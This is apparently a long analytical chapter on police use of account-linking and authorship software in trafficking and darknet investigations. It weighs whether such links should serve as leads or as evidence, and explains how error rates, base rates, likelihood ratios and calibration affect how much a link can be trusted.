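Marinus Analytics owns Traffic Jam. In *Testimony of Cara Jones*, Jones (2025), the company's chief executive, told a US congressional subcommittee that more than 200 public safety agencies on three continents use it, including analysts in 30 field offices of the Department of Homeland Security. Traffic Jam has indexed over 1.3 billion records, and the United States alone produces more than 75 million such advertisements a year. Jones had earlier described the product much as Saxena describes academic tools. In VentureBeat's *How AI can fight human trafficking*, she said it narrows the search, leaves conclusions about crimes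 to people and involves human review throughout.

Jones went further in Congress, claiming that Traffic Jam's records corroborate victims' testimony and make it more credible to judges and juries. Whether they do depends on the record. If a girl testifies that a man took her to Denver in March, a saved advertisement from Denver in March with her photograph in it supports her, even if the software has no linking function. A claim that the same man posted forty other advertisements may instead rest on the software's grouping.

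Spotlight began at Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, and investigators first tried it around the 2015 Super Bowl. Thorn (2024) announced that it was moving the tool to a new home under Kristin Boorse, who had overseen it for ten years. A talk listed by O'Reilly (2018) described how it uses network analysis, changes over time and language processing to find groups of related advertisements. *AI puts Spotlight on victim identification* (Runyon, 2025) reports that it has more than 8,000 users in the United States and Canada, and that daily users say it saves them 60 percent of their time. Thorn cautioned on Spotlight's page that the tool's time savings were officers' own subjective estimates.

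Most police don't have access to either tool. *Human-Centered Approach to Technology to Combat Human Trafficking* (Deeb-Swihart, 2022) cites a survey which found that only 5 percent of US police departments had software for uncovering connections between pieces of data in 2017.

### What researchers learned from police users

Deeb-Swihart interviewed 16 people who had worked on trafficking cases, 15 in the United States and one in Canada, for 30 to 90 minutes each. Nine took up only cases that came to them through a tip, a hotline or a patrol officer who noticed something odd. The other seven also searched advertisements for possible victims.

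The officers used search results as a starting point. One described entering a phone number into Traffic Jam to list the places where a person had been advertised, then trying to get hotel records or video. Another searched for the number on Facebook and Google and ran an image search. This officer once found a woman who had used the same number on Facebook and in an escort advertisement. The match revealed her real name, which the officer could use to find her date of birth and address in police databases. The connections in both accounts came from phone numbers and photographs, not writing style.

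After using the software, officers faced the hardest step, which was finding the person, often several times, and persuading them to talk. They needed to do this because a case at trial frequently depends on the victim's interview. The sample over-represents enthusiasts. Most participants came from the south-east and south-west of the United States, and they had better technology than most departments. Deeb-Swihart also worked with the makers of both tools.

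Daggett, Waugh and colleagues (2019) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory interviewed more than 35 organisations for *The Human Trafficking Technology Roadmap*, a broader study for the Department of Homeland Security. The organisations included police forces, prosecutors, companies and charities, and the researchers watched some of them at work. They described how an advertisement leads to a sting. An officer poses as a buyer and arranges a meeting while a surveillance team watches for whoever drives the advertised person there. One team then talks to that person and asks for consent to search their phone, while another detains the driver. The meeting gives investigators a driver, a car and perhaps a phone containing instructions, which they could not get from the advertisements alone.

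Account records have become harder to get. Backpage was a US company that answered court orders, but Daggett and colleagues found that companies outside US jurisdiction hosted many of the sites that replaced it. An investigator with a good link may therefore be unable to subpoena the account records.

The British police trial of Traffic Jam came closest to a field test. Essex Police and Greater Manchester Police used a version that ranked advertisements by apparent risk of trafficking for eight months. Police STAR Fund's *Semi automated identification of sex trafficking victims and perpetrators* reports that measurable outcomes were "modest" and that forces needed staff to turn the output into usable intelligence. Doubts remained about the risk scores, partly because advertisers' marketing habits can affect them. The evaluators thought the tool's ability to build networks of related advertisements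 might be more useful. Jones told Congress about the same enhancement without mentioning the modest results.

### Links that never reach court

A network of related advertisements can be useful even if no prosecutor shows it to a jury. Meyer and Shelley, in *Human Trafficking Network Investigations*, began with one Backpage advertisement in San Francisco that listed two phone numbers. They searched Memex, a database funded by the US military's research agency, and followed phone numbers, web addresses and reused text to other advertisements. An analyst often had to sort shared misspellings and stock phrases by hand because the software of the time handled them badly. They ended with 350,000 advertisements and 55 websites.

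Federal prosecutors announced indictments two years after the analysis went to a federal agency. In between, police used undercover work and their own closed records. The indictments covered 58 cities, about half of which the analysis had found. The analysis underestimated the size of this network, but shared phones can also cause overestimates by merging separate operations, as they can in IDTraffickers. The number of linked advertisements is therefore a poor measure of a network's size unless somebody checks the links.

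The map also showed police in several cities that local operations they had been treating as separate were connected. Knowing this can keep two forces from unknowingly investigating the same people, or one force from arresting a local driver just as another gets close to the organiser. For this purpose, the link only has to be strong enough to justify a phone call between forces.

It is hard to say how much the software contributed. Meyer had worked on Memex. Jones told Congress that Traffic Jam played a critical role in an Oregon case with 30,000 customer bookings, apparently the same prosecution. Both tools may have helped, but neither account includes a comparison with what detectives would have found without them.

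Police have the strongest reason to act on a weak lead when they are looking for a missing child. Spotlight compares pictures of missing children with escort advertisements and sends possible matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Spotlight on AI* (2025) reported 541 matches in 2024. Analysts checked each match and sent it to police only if they believed it was the right child, but NCMEC did not publish how many matches passed this check. In one case, police in Miami-Dade found a girl who had been missing for more than two years and arrested her trafficker. Jones reported that Traffic Jam had located 734 missing people aged 13 to 25 in advertisements after screening 60,000 records. If a match is wrong, officers may knock on the door of an adult who is selling sex by choice, which is intrusive and can be frightening. But most people would accept more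 of those errors to find a child than to arrest a drug dealer.

There is no public evidence that any police force uses the academic tools VendorLink, IDTraffickers and MATCHED in investigations. Two companies, CFLW Cyber Strategies in the Netherlands and Bashpole Software in the United States, contributed to the research, but Saxena left deployment and practical testing to future work. University software does sometimes reach the police. Traffic Jam grew out of an undergraduate thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Memex database, now called TellFinder, has users in federal, state and local agencies.

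## Three views on how much a link should count

Detectives in the trafficking cases used links to decide where to look, and prosecutors seldom had to explain one to a jury. People disagree about whether links should also be used as evidence. Developers of account-linking software and most police organisations want links to serve only as leads. Some forensic linguists, legal scholars and prosecutors would let a jury hear about a link once someone has measured how often such links are wrong. Civil liberties groups and defence lawyers reply that a lead can do serious damage even if it never becomes evidence.

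Police and their critics have argued about this mostly in the context of face recognition. Officers give the software a photograph of an unknown person, and it compares the face with a database, often of mugshots, and returns a ranked list of similar faces. An examiner then looks through the list for a match, a result that names a person as a possible fit. The list is much like the one the analyst sees for NorthPier, except that every entry is supposed to be a real, named person, so a mistake can lead police to the wrong person's home in fewer steps.

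### A lead and nothing more

In IDTraffickers, Saxena and colleagues first advised police not to depend "solely" on the analysis as evidence in a prosecution, which would let a prosecutor use it alongside other evidence. They then went further and asked police to treat the findings as tools for investigation, "not as direct evidence". In the thesis, Saxena combined the two and advised against relying "solely on this analysis as direct evidence". The researchers plainly do not think a link is enough to prove a case on its own, but it is less clear whether they would let a jury hear about one.

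Their main reason for caution is the lack of ground truth. Saxena writes that evaluating the models "becomes speculative" when nobody knows who really controls the accounts. In IDTraffickers, for example, the classifier confused vendor 742 with vendor 4310, both of whom typed long runs of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. Because the labels came from telephone numbers, the researchers could not say whether the software had made a mistake or one vendor had two labels. A detective may be able to settle that by finding out who paid for the phones, but a juror would have only the advertisements and a score, which is a good reason to leave the question with the detective.

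A Maryland appeals court made a blunter argument about face recognition in *Geiger v. State* (2017), which Rouse quotes in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*. "Reliability does not matter", the judges wrote, because nobody offers the result as proof at trial and it only gives detectives a lead. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Detectives act on anonymous tips every day without knowing how often such tips are right, and they usually drop a bad one when nothing turns up to support it. Even the defence lawyer Garvie (2023), a critic of police face recognition, points out that some departments have consulted psychics. Requiring police to follow only scientifically proven leads would prevent most investigations.

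A warning in a research paper is not binding, and Saxena went further in the thesis. Saxena and three colleagues wrote a 31-question questionnaire for people who design, test or use authorship tools. It covers privacy, fairness, transparency and harm to society, and assigns each question to a role, such as developer or end user. Saxena then answered the questions for IDTraffickers and reported that the project had no stated assessment of its data-protection risks and no blind evaluation by outsiders. Users had no way to correct a wrong attribution, and nobody had set out how a person would review the results.

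One item in the questionnaire asks whether automated processing leads to decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Saxena answered that the researchers had masked personal details and warned police about relying on the results, but had not described any protection for someone the software wrongly identifies. The thesis recommends that police verify a result before taking any legal action. It says that before a prosecutor uses a result, researchers must validate and test the method, and a qualified expert must be able to explain it to jurors and withstand cross-examination. Even the most cautious document on account linking therefore allows a link to become evidence. Police forces don't have to fill in the questionnaire, which Saxena describes as a means of raising awareness and says still needs rigorous testing in real projects.

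### What the police policies require

Police organisations use nearly the same language as the tool makers. The International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) calls a face recognition result "a strong clue, and nothing more", as quoted in Wessler's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024). The IACP's *Guiding Principles for Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* includes "lead generation purposes only" among the five principles of a task force that the association ran with a technology non-profit. Raman, a senior Justice Department official, said in *Associate Deputy Attorney General Sujit Raman Delivers Remarks* that the FBI uses the technology for "investigative leads, but nothing more". Raman argued that public trust would have to come from dull things such as training manuals, work logs and compliance audits.

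The policies differ on how far a match can support an arrest. Michigan State Police print on each report that the result "is not probable cause to arrest". Under New York's patrol guide, which Garvie also quotes, a possible match "alone" is not probable cause, so a match combined with something else might be. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition* forbids deputies to use a match as the "sole basis" for an arrest or an identification. Orlando's officers must act on "the agency's own identity determination", according to Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice campaign group. An officer who looked at the two photographs and agreed with the software could claim to have made that determination.

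Police Chief Magazine has the broadest wording, telling officers never to make the images the sole basis for "any law enforcement action". Taken literally, that would stop an officer from knocking on a door to ask questions, which is one purpose of a lead.

Detroit has rewritten its policy to close some of these gaps. Under the 2019 version, officers had to establish any connection between a suspect and a crime through "further investigation", and showing a witness the suspect's photograph counted as further investigation. The city changed the phrase to "further independent investigation" when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. The new policy is part of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

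Detroit officers must now establish probable cause by methods other than face recognition. Even a match combined with a witness's choice from a lineup does not permit an arrest without "additional independent reliable evidence". Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. The officer in charge must attach the face recognition report to any request for a warrant against a person it names and, if charges follow, give it to the county prosecutor. Each report lists the flaws in the photograph and includes a warning that every result will be false if the suspect's picture is not in the database. The same warning would suit a tool that links online accounts.

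The policy allows searches only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, and an officer who breaks it faces dismissal. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. The department was still using the lead-only sentence in May 2025 (Detroit Police Department, 2025). Officers ran nine searches in 2025 and got one lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Detroit's rule is much stricter than the usual one, and police in most places would find it less convenient.

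### Evidence, once somebody has tested it

If the reason for keeping a link from a jury is that nobody knows how often links are wrong, the obvious remedy is to measure how often they are. Courts let DNA analysts tell jurors how rare a profile is because scientists can estimate it. President Obama's science advisers applied the same principle to other forensic methods in a 2016 review, which Garvie quotes. They wrote that without estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless". By that standard, a score of 0.80 is also meaningless on its own, and its makers would have to supply estimates of its accuracy.

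Saxena cites the forensic linguist Carole Chaski, who has proposed ways to measure the accuracy of authorship methods so that they can meet US court standards. Shunichi Ishihara and other researchers who compare texts for forensic purposes have argued that a test counts only if it reproduces the conditions of the case and uses relevant data. A jury could learn little about pill sellers in 2026 from an error rate measured on Backpage advertisements from 2016. These researchers want experts to report the strength of the resemblance, usually as a likelihood ratio, and leave the court to decide who did it.

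Some scholars would also restrict the kind of software used. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist there, have argued that the criminal justice system should use models whose workings people can inspect, and that such models need not be less accurate. An interpretable model might link the NorthPier accounts by showing that both misspell the same word, that three of 4,000 vendors do, and that two of the three also put the currency sign after the price. A defence expert could check those counts but could not check a style vector in the same way. However, the older, more transparent measures that the VendorLink researchers tried gave most advertisements by the same vendor very low similarity scores, so an interpretable model for this kind of text would have to do much better.

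Prosecutors have used blockchain tracing at trial, where an expert can take jurors through the transactions. They would presumably argue that the software only speeds up work a person can check. The comparison gives less support to a link based on writing, which nobody can check in the same way.

Two further arguments for letting tested links into court are stronger than the comparison with blockchains. One is that a link gains value as other evidence reduces the number of candidates. The hypothetical tool that falsely links one pair of accounts in a thousand produced about four false links in a search of 4,000. If postmarks and dates had already cut the candidates to ten, it would produce a false link in only about one search in a hundred. A rule that always keeps the link from the jury discards that information.

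The other is that the accused may want to use the link in their defense. If the software finds that NorthPier's advertisements resemble those of a seller who is already in prison in another country, the man from Ohio would want the jury to know. Resemblance has cleared people before, as in the case of Richard Jones, which Rouse describes. Jones spent about 17 years in prison for a robbery before the witness who had identified him saw his photograph beside a lookalike's and could not tell them apart.

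Saxena concludes that authorship techniques have often fallen short of the standards courts apply to scientific testimony, which has confined them to investigations. With today's tools, then, people who would admit a tested link as evidence and people who would use links only as leads mostly agree about what should happen at a trial. They disagree about whether the restriction to investigations is permanent. A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine output that no expert presents.

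### Why a lead may need more than a warning

Garvie replies to the Maryland judges that reliability matters a great deal, even for a lead. An officer who doesn't know how often a method is right cannot know how much more investigation to do before making an arrest. A match would come with the same warning whether the method was right nine times in ten or one time in ten. Researchers have tested face recognition programs and, separately, people's ability to compare faces, but Garvie found no study that comprehensively tested the two together, as police use them. The same complaint applies to a link an analyst picks from a ranked list.

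A lead also affects the evidence that police collect afterwards. Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the example of a photo lineup. Software searches a huge database for the face most like the suspect's, and police show that face to a witness with five others that they chose less carefully. If the software has picked an innocent lookalike, the witness is likely to pick the same person. Police then believe they have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

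With account links, a linguist can play the role of an eyewitness. If the analyst asks a linguist to compare NorthPier with BlueHarbour, the two will look alike, because the software chose BlueHarbour for its similarity to NorthPier. A linguist who sees only those two accounts learns nothing about other vendors who write the same way. A fairer test would mix BlueHarbour's advertisements with those of several other close matches and not tell the linguist which account the software chose.

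Wessler concludes that warnings have failed, since police in several places made wrongful arrests despite them. He admits that nobody knows why. Officers may trust computers too much, lack training, or want to close cases quickly, and few face consequences. The ACLU therefore wants strong bans on police face recognition, and more than 20 jurisdictions had adopted such bans by 2024. The argument is weaker against account linking, because investigators still have to find a person and the alternative may be no investigation at all.

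A lead can also harm someone before any trial. The government seldom offers face recognition as proof of identity, but its use as a lead has still resulted in an unknown number of arrests and charges, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). Most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. Garvie mentions an innocent man who considered pleading guilty for fear of a 20-year sentence. A person in that position may never learn how the police got the name, let alone have a chance to challenge it. The man from Ohio would probably never learn why agents had read his records, even if they dropped him as a suspect.

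Another problem is that courts do not test a method unless someone offers it as proof. Garvie writes that face recognition's status as a lead "has largely shielded it from court scrutiny for over 20 years". Rouse, who teaches at New York University's law school, counted three appellate decisions between 2001 and 2025 that examined face recognition, and none assessed whether it was reliable.

Rouse calls it "witness-washing" when police run a search, build a human decision around the result, and disclose only the human decision. Usually, the software finds a face, a witness picks it from a lineup, and the prosecution tells the court only about the witness. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* raises a similar worry about warrant applications that read as though a person had made a confident match.

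An investigator could easily do this with an account link. An agent might swear that, in the agent's experience, the same person wrote the refund paragraphs of NorthPier and BlueHarbour, and not mention the program that put them side by side. Agents may omit facts from an affidavit, as Franklin did in the Pagan case, although there is no sign that Franklin omitted anything of this kind. No public record shows how often this happens with links. Critics can fairly say that secrecy would explain the lack of records, but the record would look the same if the practice were very rare.

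Rouse adds that secrecy deprives the defence of useful information. A list of similar faces shows how many people an observer might confuse with the suspect, and a list that ranks GreyGull just below BlueHarbour shows that sellers can be confused in the same way. Police use the list to find one person, but much of it gives reasons to doubt the match.

The critics disagree on a remedy. According to Forensic Resources' *A Forensic Without the Science*, a summary of one of Garvie's reports, Garvie wants prosecutors to disclose face recognition searches and courts to refuse them as evidence. Right on Crime values the technology but wants firmer rules. It has highlighted two Florida bills that would have barred police from putting someone in a lineup after a face recognition search unless they had an independent reason to suspect that person. Neither bill got a hearing in 2026. Detroit accepted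 nearly the same restriction only after a lawsuit.

### Where the three views part

All sides accept that links are sometimes wrong. For those who would use links only as leads, the error rate mainly determines how much time detectives waste. Those who would admit a tested link as evidence need a figure good enough to give a jury, and the critics want such a figure before police act on a link at all. How large the error rates are and whether anyone can measure them without ground truth are partly technical questions.

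All three views also rely on corroboration, so it matters whether police actually obtain it. There is a related dispute about the use of links before trial, because calling a link a "lead" does not settle whether it should help justify a subpoena, a search or an arrest.

People divide less predictably over disclosure. The chiefs of large US police forces recommended in 2021 that face recognition be disclosed to defendants, according to Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance*, though a prosecutor who sees a link as only a guide might see no reason to mention it. In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously required such disclosure, as reported in EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026).

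The tool makers and their harshest critics nearly agree on admissibility, since neither group thinks a jury should convict based on the current software's output alone. The tool makers trust detectives to find better evidence, but the critics suspect that the software will have shaped that evidence too.

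## How often the links are wrong

Published tests of account-linking software measure how well it reproduces groups of advertisements that researchers had already sorted by another method, usually by telephone number or account name. The tests don't show how often two linked accounts belong to different people, which is what detectives, defence lawyers and judges want to know. The scores are often high, but investigators can easily read too much into them.

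### Finding one vendor's advertisements

The main measure for escort advertisements is R-precision. Suppose the software is given one advertisement whose vendor has ten others in the database. It retrieves the ten it ranks closest, and if eight are the vendor's, R-precision for that search is 0.8. Researchers run thousands of searches and take the average.

On the IDTraffickers data, Saxena and colleagues' best model, DeCLUTR, had an average score of 0.885 after training on the advertisements, up from 0.164 before. They tested it by taking a fifth of the advertisements, which they had kept out of training, and searching for matches among those used in training. The top result had the right vendor label 97 percent of the time. Results varied widely between vendors and were worse for those with few advertisements. The researchers had also dropped every vendor with fewer than five advertisements,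 so the data contain nobody who had just started trading.

Some of the success probably comes from sellers who post nearly the same text every week, which the software can match easily. Saxena found these near-copies hard to identify and remove from the Backpage data. They can't explain all of the success, though, because the model should have found them fairly easily even before training, when it put a correct advertisement first in only 32 percent of searches.

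The test was still easier than an investigation. Every search had a match to find, which may not be true for NorthPier. Calculating R-precision also requires knowing how many advertisements the vendor has, which the analyst is trying to find out. And the model had trained on other advertisements by the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle vendors it had not seen.

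MATCHED was a fairer test of that. Its text-and-picture model scored 0.925 in the South, where Saxena had trained it, and averaged 0.720 in the three other regions. In those regions, roughly 28 of every 100 advertisements it retrieved had another vendor's label. The table separates vendors who had also advertised in the South from those new to the model.

| Region | All vendors | Vendors also in the South | Vendors new to the model |
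|---|---|---|---|
| South (training region) | 0.925 | | |
| Midwest | 0.657 | 0.503 | 0.620 |
| West | 0.786 | 0.710 | 0.727 |
| Northeast | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.555 |

The model did better on new vendors than on familiar ones in the Midwest but worse in the Northeast, so unfamiliar vendors do not seem to be the main reason for the drop. Saxena attributes it to new combinations of text and pictures, but the score for the model's text vectors alone fell almost as far, from 0.919 to 0.742. A simpler possible explanation is that in the South the model was searching advertisements it had trained on.

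The columns are also inconsistent. In all three new regions, the score for all vendors is higher than the score for either group, which can't happen if all the figures are plain averages over the same searches. Perhaps Saxena averaged some by advertisement and others by vendor. Either way, the size of the drop matters more than the exact figures. Pictures alone did badly everywhere, with an R-precision of 0.11 in the South and 0.15 elsewhere.

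The advertisements for all four regions came from one website over the same five months. Saxena accepts that a true test on unfamiliar material would need advertisements from another platform.

### VendorLink's mistakes

VendorLink's developers tested their classifier on other websites. It first reached a macro-F1 of 0.901 on advertisements from its three training markets that they had held back from training. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of a vendor's advertisements without wrongly including other people's. Macro-F1 averages this score over vendors, so small sellers count as much as big ones.

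Saxena and colleagues then ran the classifier on other markets without further training. It labelled about 74 percent of the advertisements correctly on Valhalla and Berlusconi, and about 65 percent on Traderoute and Agora. The correct label for any vendor outside the classifier's list was "others", so these figures include many advertisements for which it did not have to identify a particular seller. Models trained on the new markets' own advertisements labelled 90 and 88 percent correctly. Police can train such models only after they have collected a new market's advertisements and decided who wrote them.

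The classifier made some errors because advertisements were similar. It confused an advertisement by appleinc for counterfeit €50 notes with another for counterfeit $100 bills. Both used the word "COUNTERFEIT" in capitals and praised the quality of the notes. It also confused two pill advertisements that began "[usa to usa]" and gave a price of 19.99. A detective would recognise that many sellers write such things. Still, the classifier did not depend on the product alone. Its F1 score was 0.934 for the vendor googleyed, who sold goods in 63 categories.

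Other errors came from accounts that wrote differently on different markets. The vendor medicalznl advertised in capitals on one of the training markets and mostly in small letters on Valhalla or Berlusconi, and the original classifier missed the connection. A smaller model, trained on the new markets, linked the accounts. Saxena and colleagues treat this as one seller changing style and the new model learning the change. But the evidence would look the same if somebody else had taken the medicalznl name on the second market.

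The same uncertainty affects the suspected aliases. The researchers counted 71 potential aliases in the three main markets, 3 on Valhalla and Berlusconi, and 10 on Traderoute and Agora. They confirmed none of the 84 and wrote that, without ground truth, they could not comment confidently on the accuracy of the links. They also could not check which of the low-scoring lookalike names belonged to copycats.

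### Nobody checked who ran the accounts

Wrong labels can make the software look better or worse than it is. If one person advertised under two unconnected telephone numbers, a correct link between the two sets of advertisements counts as an error, which may have happened with vendors 742 and 4310. If two people shared a phone, a wrong link between their advertisements counts as correct. Nobody knows which happens more often, so 0.885 could be too high or too low as a measure of finding the same person.

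The telephone numbers themselves are uncertain. The neural network that Saxena used got every digit right in 98.9 percent of cases in a test made up almost entirely of artificially disguised numbers. Saxena ran it five times on the real advertisements and got the same numbers each time. This shows that it is consistent, but it could have misread a digit the same way each time.

The test also has a selection problem, because the researchers found numbers in only about two in five of the advertisements they collected and had to leave out the rest, which had no labels. Police need a writing-style tool most for the advertisements without numbers. Sellers who leave out their number, or hide it too well for software to read, may also take more care over what they write, and the test can't show how the tool performs on their advertisements.

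Police have better labels than university researchers. Seized laptops and guilty pleas such as Albie Pagan's could supply a test set, but it would be biased because sellers who conceal their connections well are less likely to end up in the data. Pagan, for example, wanted customers to recognise H00k3d. Testers would also need to know who wrote the text, because more than one person worked on TrustedTraphouse's accounts.

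### Unfamiliar platforms and disguised writing

Researchers outside the police can get more reliable labels by using people who identify themselves. Lermen and colleagues did this to match Hacker News users to LinkedIn pages. Their system can decline to answer, and when they set it so that 99 percent of its answers were correct, it found 45.1 percent of the pages. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent. At the same level of accuracy, their system matched only 2.8 percent of Reddit users across different film communities. A seller who writes only about pills is probably more like these Reddit users than the Hacker News users.

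Lermen and colleagues admit that people who link to their own LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity, so the system would probably find fewer people in practice. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases. Even if it does, the share of answers that are right will not carry over, because every user in the main tests had a match to find. At the 99 percent setting, the system guessed wrongly for a little under half a percent of users. If only one user in 100 had a LinkedIn page in the collection and the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same, about half of the system's answers would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues also note that when a match is unlikely to exist, any guess is probably false.

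Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested how disguising the writing in news articles affects a system's ability to identify who wrote them, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model. In one test, the system had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article, and half the articles were by other people. Its F1 score was 0.827 with 500 samples of the journalist's work and 0.674 with ten. They then told the model to rewrite the articles and remove the features that had revealed the author. The score fell from 0.827 to 0.561, which they describe as near random. A paraphrase without those instructions reduced it only to 0.762.

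In a harder test, the system had to name the author from a large pool. The right name was among its first three guesses for 15.6 percent of the original articles, 3.5 percent after a plain paraphrase and 1.2 percent after the guided rewriting. Newer models would probably be better at both recognising authors and hiding them, so these figures will go out of date. But a seller can paraphrase a listing in seconds, and even a plain paraphrase removed more than three quarters of the successes in this test.

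Machine-written listings are most likely to make police miss links between accounts. They could also create false links, if sellers who have never met use the same chatbot with similar instructions and end up sounding alike. None of these tests used drug advertisements, so the frequency of either error on darknet markets can only be guessed.

Deliberate imitation can cause a false link more directly. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) discusses Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing. He noticed that she used a lot of semicolons and used even more himself. A program that adds to its score for every semicolon could rate his imitation as very strong evidence that Debbie was the author. A copycat who takes over a well-reviewed vendor's name has the same reason to exaggerate that vendor's habits.

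### Why a rare error can still produce mostly false links

Suppose a police unit compares 1,400 vendors from a closed market with 1,400 on the market that replaced it, which gives 1,400 × 1,400 = 1,960,000 possible pairs. All the numbers here are invented. In 100 of the pairs, the same seller runs both accounts. The software finds 90 percent of those pairs and falsely links 0.1 percent of the others.

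True links: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False links: 1,959,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,960

Share of links that are true: 90 / (90 + 1,960) ≈ 4.4 percent

The software correctly rejects about 99.9 percent of unrelated pairs, but it still produces about 22 false links for every true one. That may be acceptable for a lead, because the unit has cut nearly two million pairs to 2,050, which a computer could check for shared PGP keys the same day. A juror who heard only the 99.9 percent figure would be badly misled.

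For half the links to be true, the false-link rate would have to fall to about one in 22,000. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a tool is that accurate, the tester would therefore need about 65,000 pairs known to be unrelated, without a single false link among them. For comparison, Barlow and colleagues scored their methods on 4,190 pairs by different authors, using texts of known authorship from fifteen collections.

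A likelihood ratio makes the same example easier to extend. The ratio here is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Before anyone runs the software, the odds that a given pair belongs together are 100 to 1,959,900, or about 1 to 19,600. Multiplying by 900 gives odds of about 0.046 to 1, which is the same 4.4 percent probability as before.

Suppose both accounts also post their parcels from the same small town. If 80 percent of true pairs do this and 0.08 percent of unrelated pairs do, the postmark has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Multiplying again gives odds of about 46 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent, though neither the link nor the postmark would have been enough alone.

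The multiplication is valid only if the second clue is independent of the first. A refund paragraph shared by NorthPier and BlueHarbour adds little, because the software has probably already counted it in its score. The postmark is much safer, though it isn't fully independent if the score also reflects sellers' descriptions of where they ship from.

The starting odds matter too, and the unit would have to guess them, because nobody knows how many sellers moved from one market to the other. If only 10 of the pairs were true instead of 100, the same link and postmark would give a probability of about 82 percent.

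### Calibrating a score

A real tool needs calibration before it can produce a likelihood ratio like 900. Barlow and colleagues explain calibration with weather forecasts. If it rains on 70 percent of the days when a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, the forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on only 60 percent of those days, the forecaster is overstating the chance, and anyone with the past forecasts and weather records can work out a correction.

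For writing, the records are pairs of texts whose authors the researcher knows, some pairs by the same person and some by different people. The researcher runs the tool on every pair and fits a line that converts scores into likelihood ratios:

log₁₀(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score

With invented fitted values of α = −5 and β = 10, a score of 0.50 would give a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. BlueHarbour's 0.80 would give 1,000 and GreyGull's 0.76 about 400. An analyst could not have guessed from the scores alone that 0.80 was two and a half times as strong as 0.76, or that 0.50 was no evidence.

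The calibration line is valid only for the kind of writing used to fit it. Experts have to decide which texts are similar enough to the case, and there is no agreed standard, so an opposing expert can dispute the choice. Calibration is harder still for darknet vendors because it requires pairs with known authors, which brings back the ground-truth problem. Nobody has calibrated VendorLink's normalised cosine similarity in this way, and Barlow and colleagues say that uncalibrated cosine scores from similar neural tools are useful only for comparing one pair with another.

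After calibrating a tool, researchers check it on a separate set of known pairs. The usual measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which averages a penalty over all the pairs:

Same author: log₂(1 + 1/LR)

Different authors: log₂(1 + LR)

Cllr is the mean of two average penalties, one for pairs of accounts with the same author and one for pairs with different authors. Lower is better. A tool that always gave a likelihood ratio of 1 would score exactly 1, so any score above 1 is worse than having no tool. Confident mistakes carry heavy penalties. A likelihood ratio of 900 is penalised by about 0.002 if the pair has one author, but by nearly 10 if it has two. There is no agreement on how far below 1 a tool should score before anyone relies on it.

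Barlow and colleagues started from LambdaG, a recent method that builds a grammar model of the suspect's writing and measures how much better it predicts a disputed text than models of other people's writing do. LambdaG replaces most topic words with their part of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". This avoids one of VendorLink's weaknesses, since two sellers can't look alike just because both name the same pill.

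LambdaG's raw scores have the form of logged likelihood ratios, but they are far too large. A score of 4 should mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the text. Many scores fell between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. The raw scores had a Cllr above 1 on every collection in the original tests. Barlow and colleagues think the main cause is repetition, because LambdaG counts each recurrence of a habit as new evidence. Drug advertisements should make this worse. If NorthPier pastes the same refund paragraph into 200 listings, LambdaG would count the same habit 200 times.

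Two corrections to the raw score need no calibration data. One divides the score by the square root of the number of words and punctuation marks in the disputed text. The other, the Hapax Correction, multiplies the score by the share of those items that appear only once, which lowers the score more for a repetitive text. Take an invented text of 2,500 items, 100 of which appear only once, with a raw score of 50, meaning a likelihood ratio of one followed by fifty zeros. The square-root method gives 50/50 = 1, a likelihood ratio of 10. The Hapax Correction gives 50 × 0.04 = 2, a likelihood ratio of 100. Both ratios are far more believable than the raw one, but they still differ by a factor of ten.

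The researchers compared the corrections with ordinary calibration on fifteen collections that included e-mails, tweets, text messages, reviews and chat logs. The Hapax Correction had a lower Cllr than calibration in 45.4 percent of tests. In 57 percent of the tests where calibration did better, the correction came within 5 percent of the calibrated result. It therefore did nearly as well as calibration without needing a separate set of case-like pairs, which would help anyone studying darknet markets, where such pairs are scarce. An examiner would still need reference writing by other sellers and would have to test the method on known pairs.

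The advertisements may also be too short. In their tests of text length, Barlow and colleagues started at 100 words and punctuation marks, while the typical advertisement in the VendorLink markets has between 40 and 100, by a slightly different count. An examiner could join an account's advertisements together, but the combined text would be more repetitive and more likely to mix two people's writing.

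### Highlighted words and other explanations

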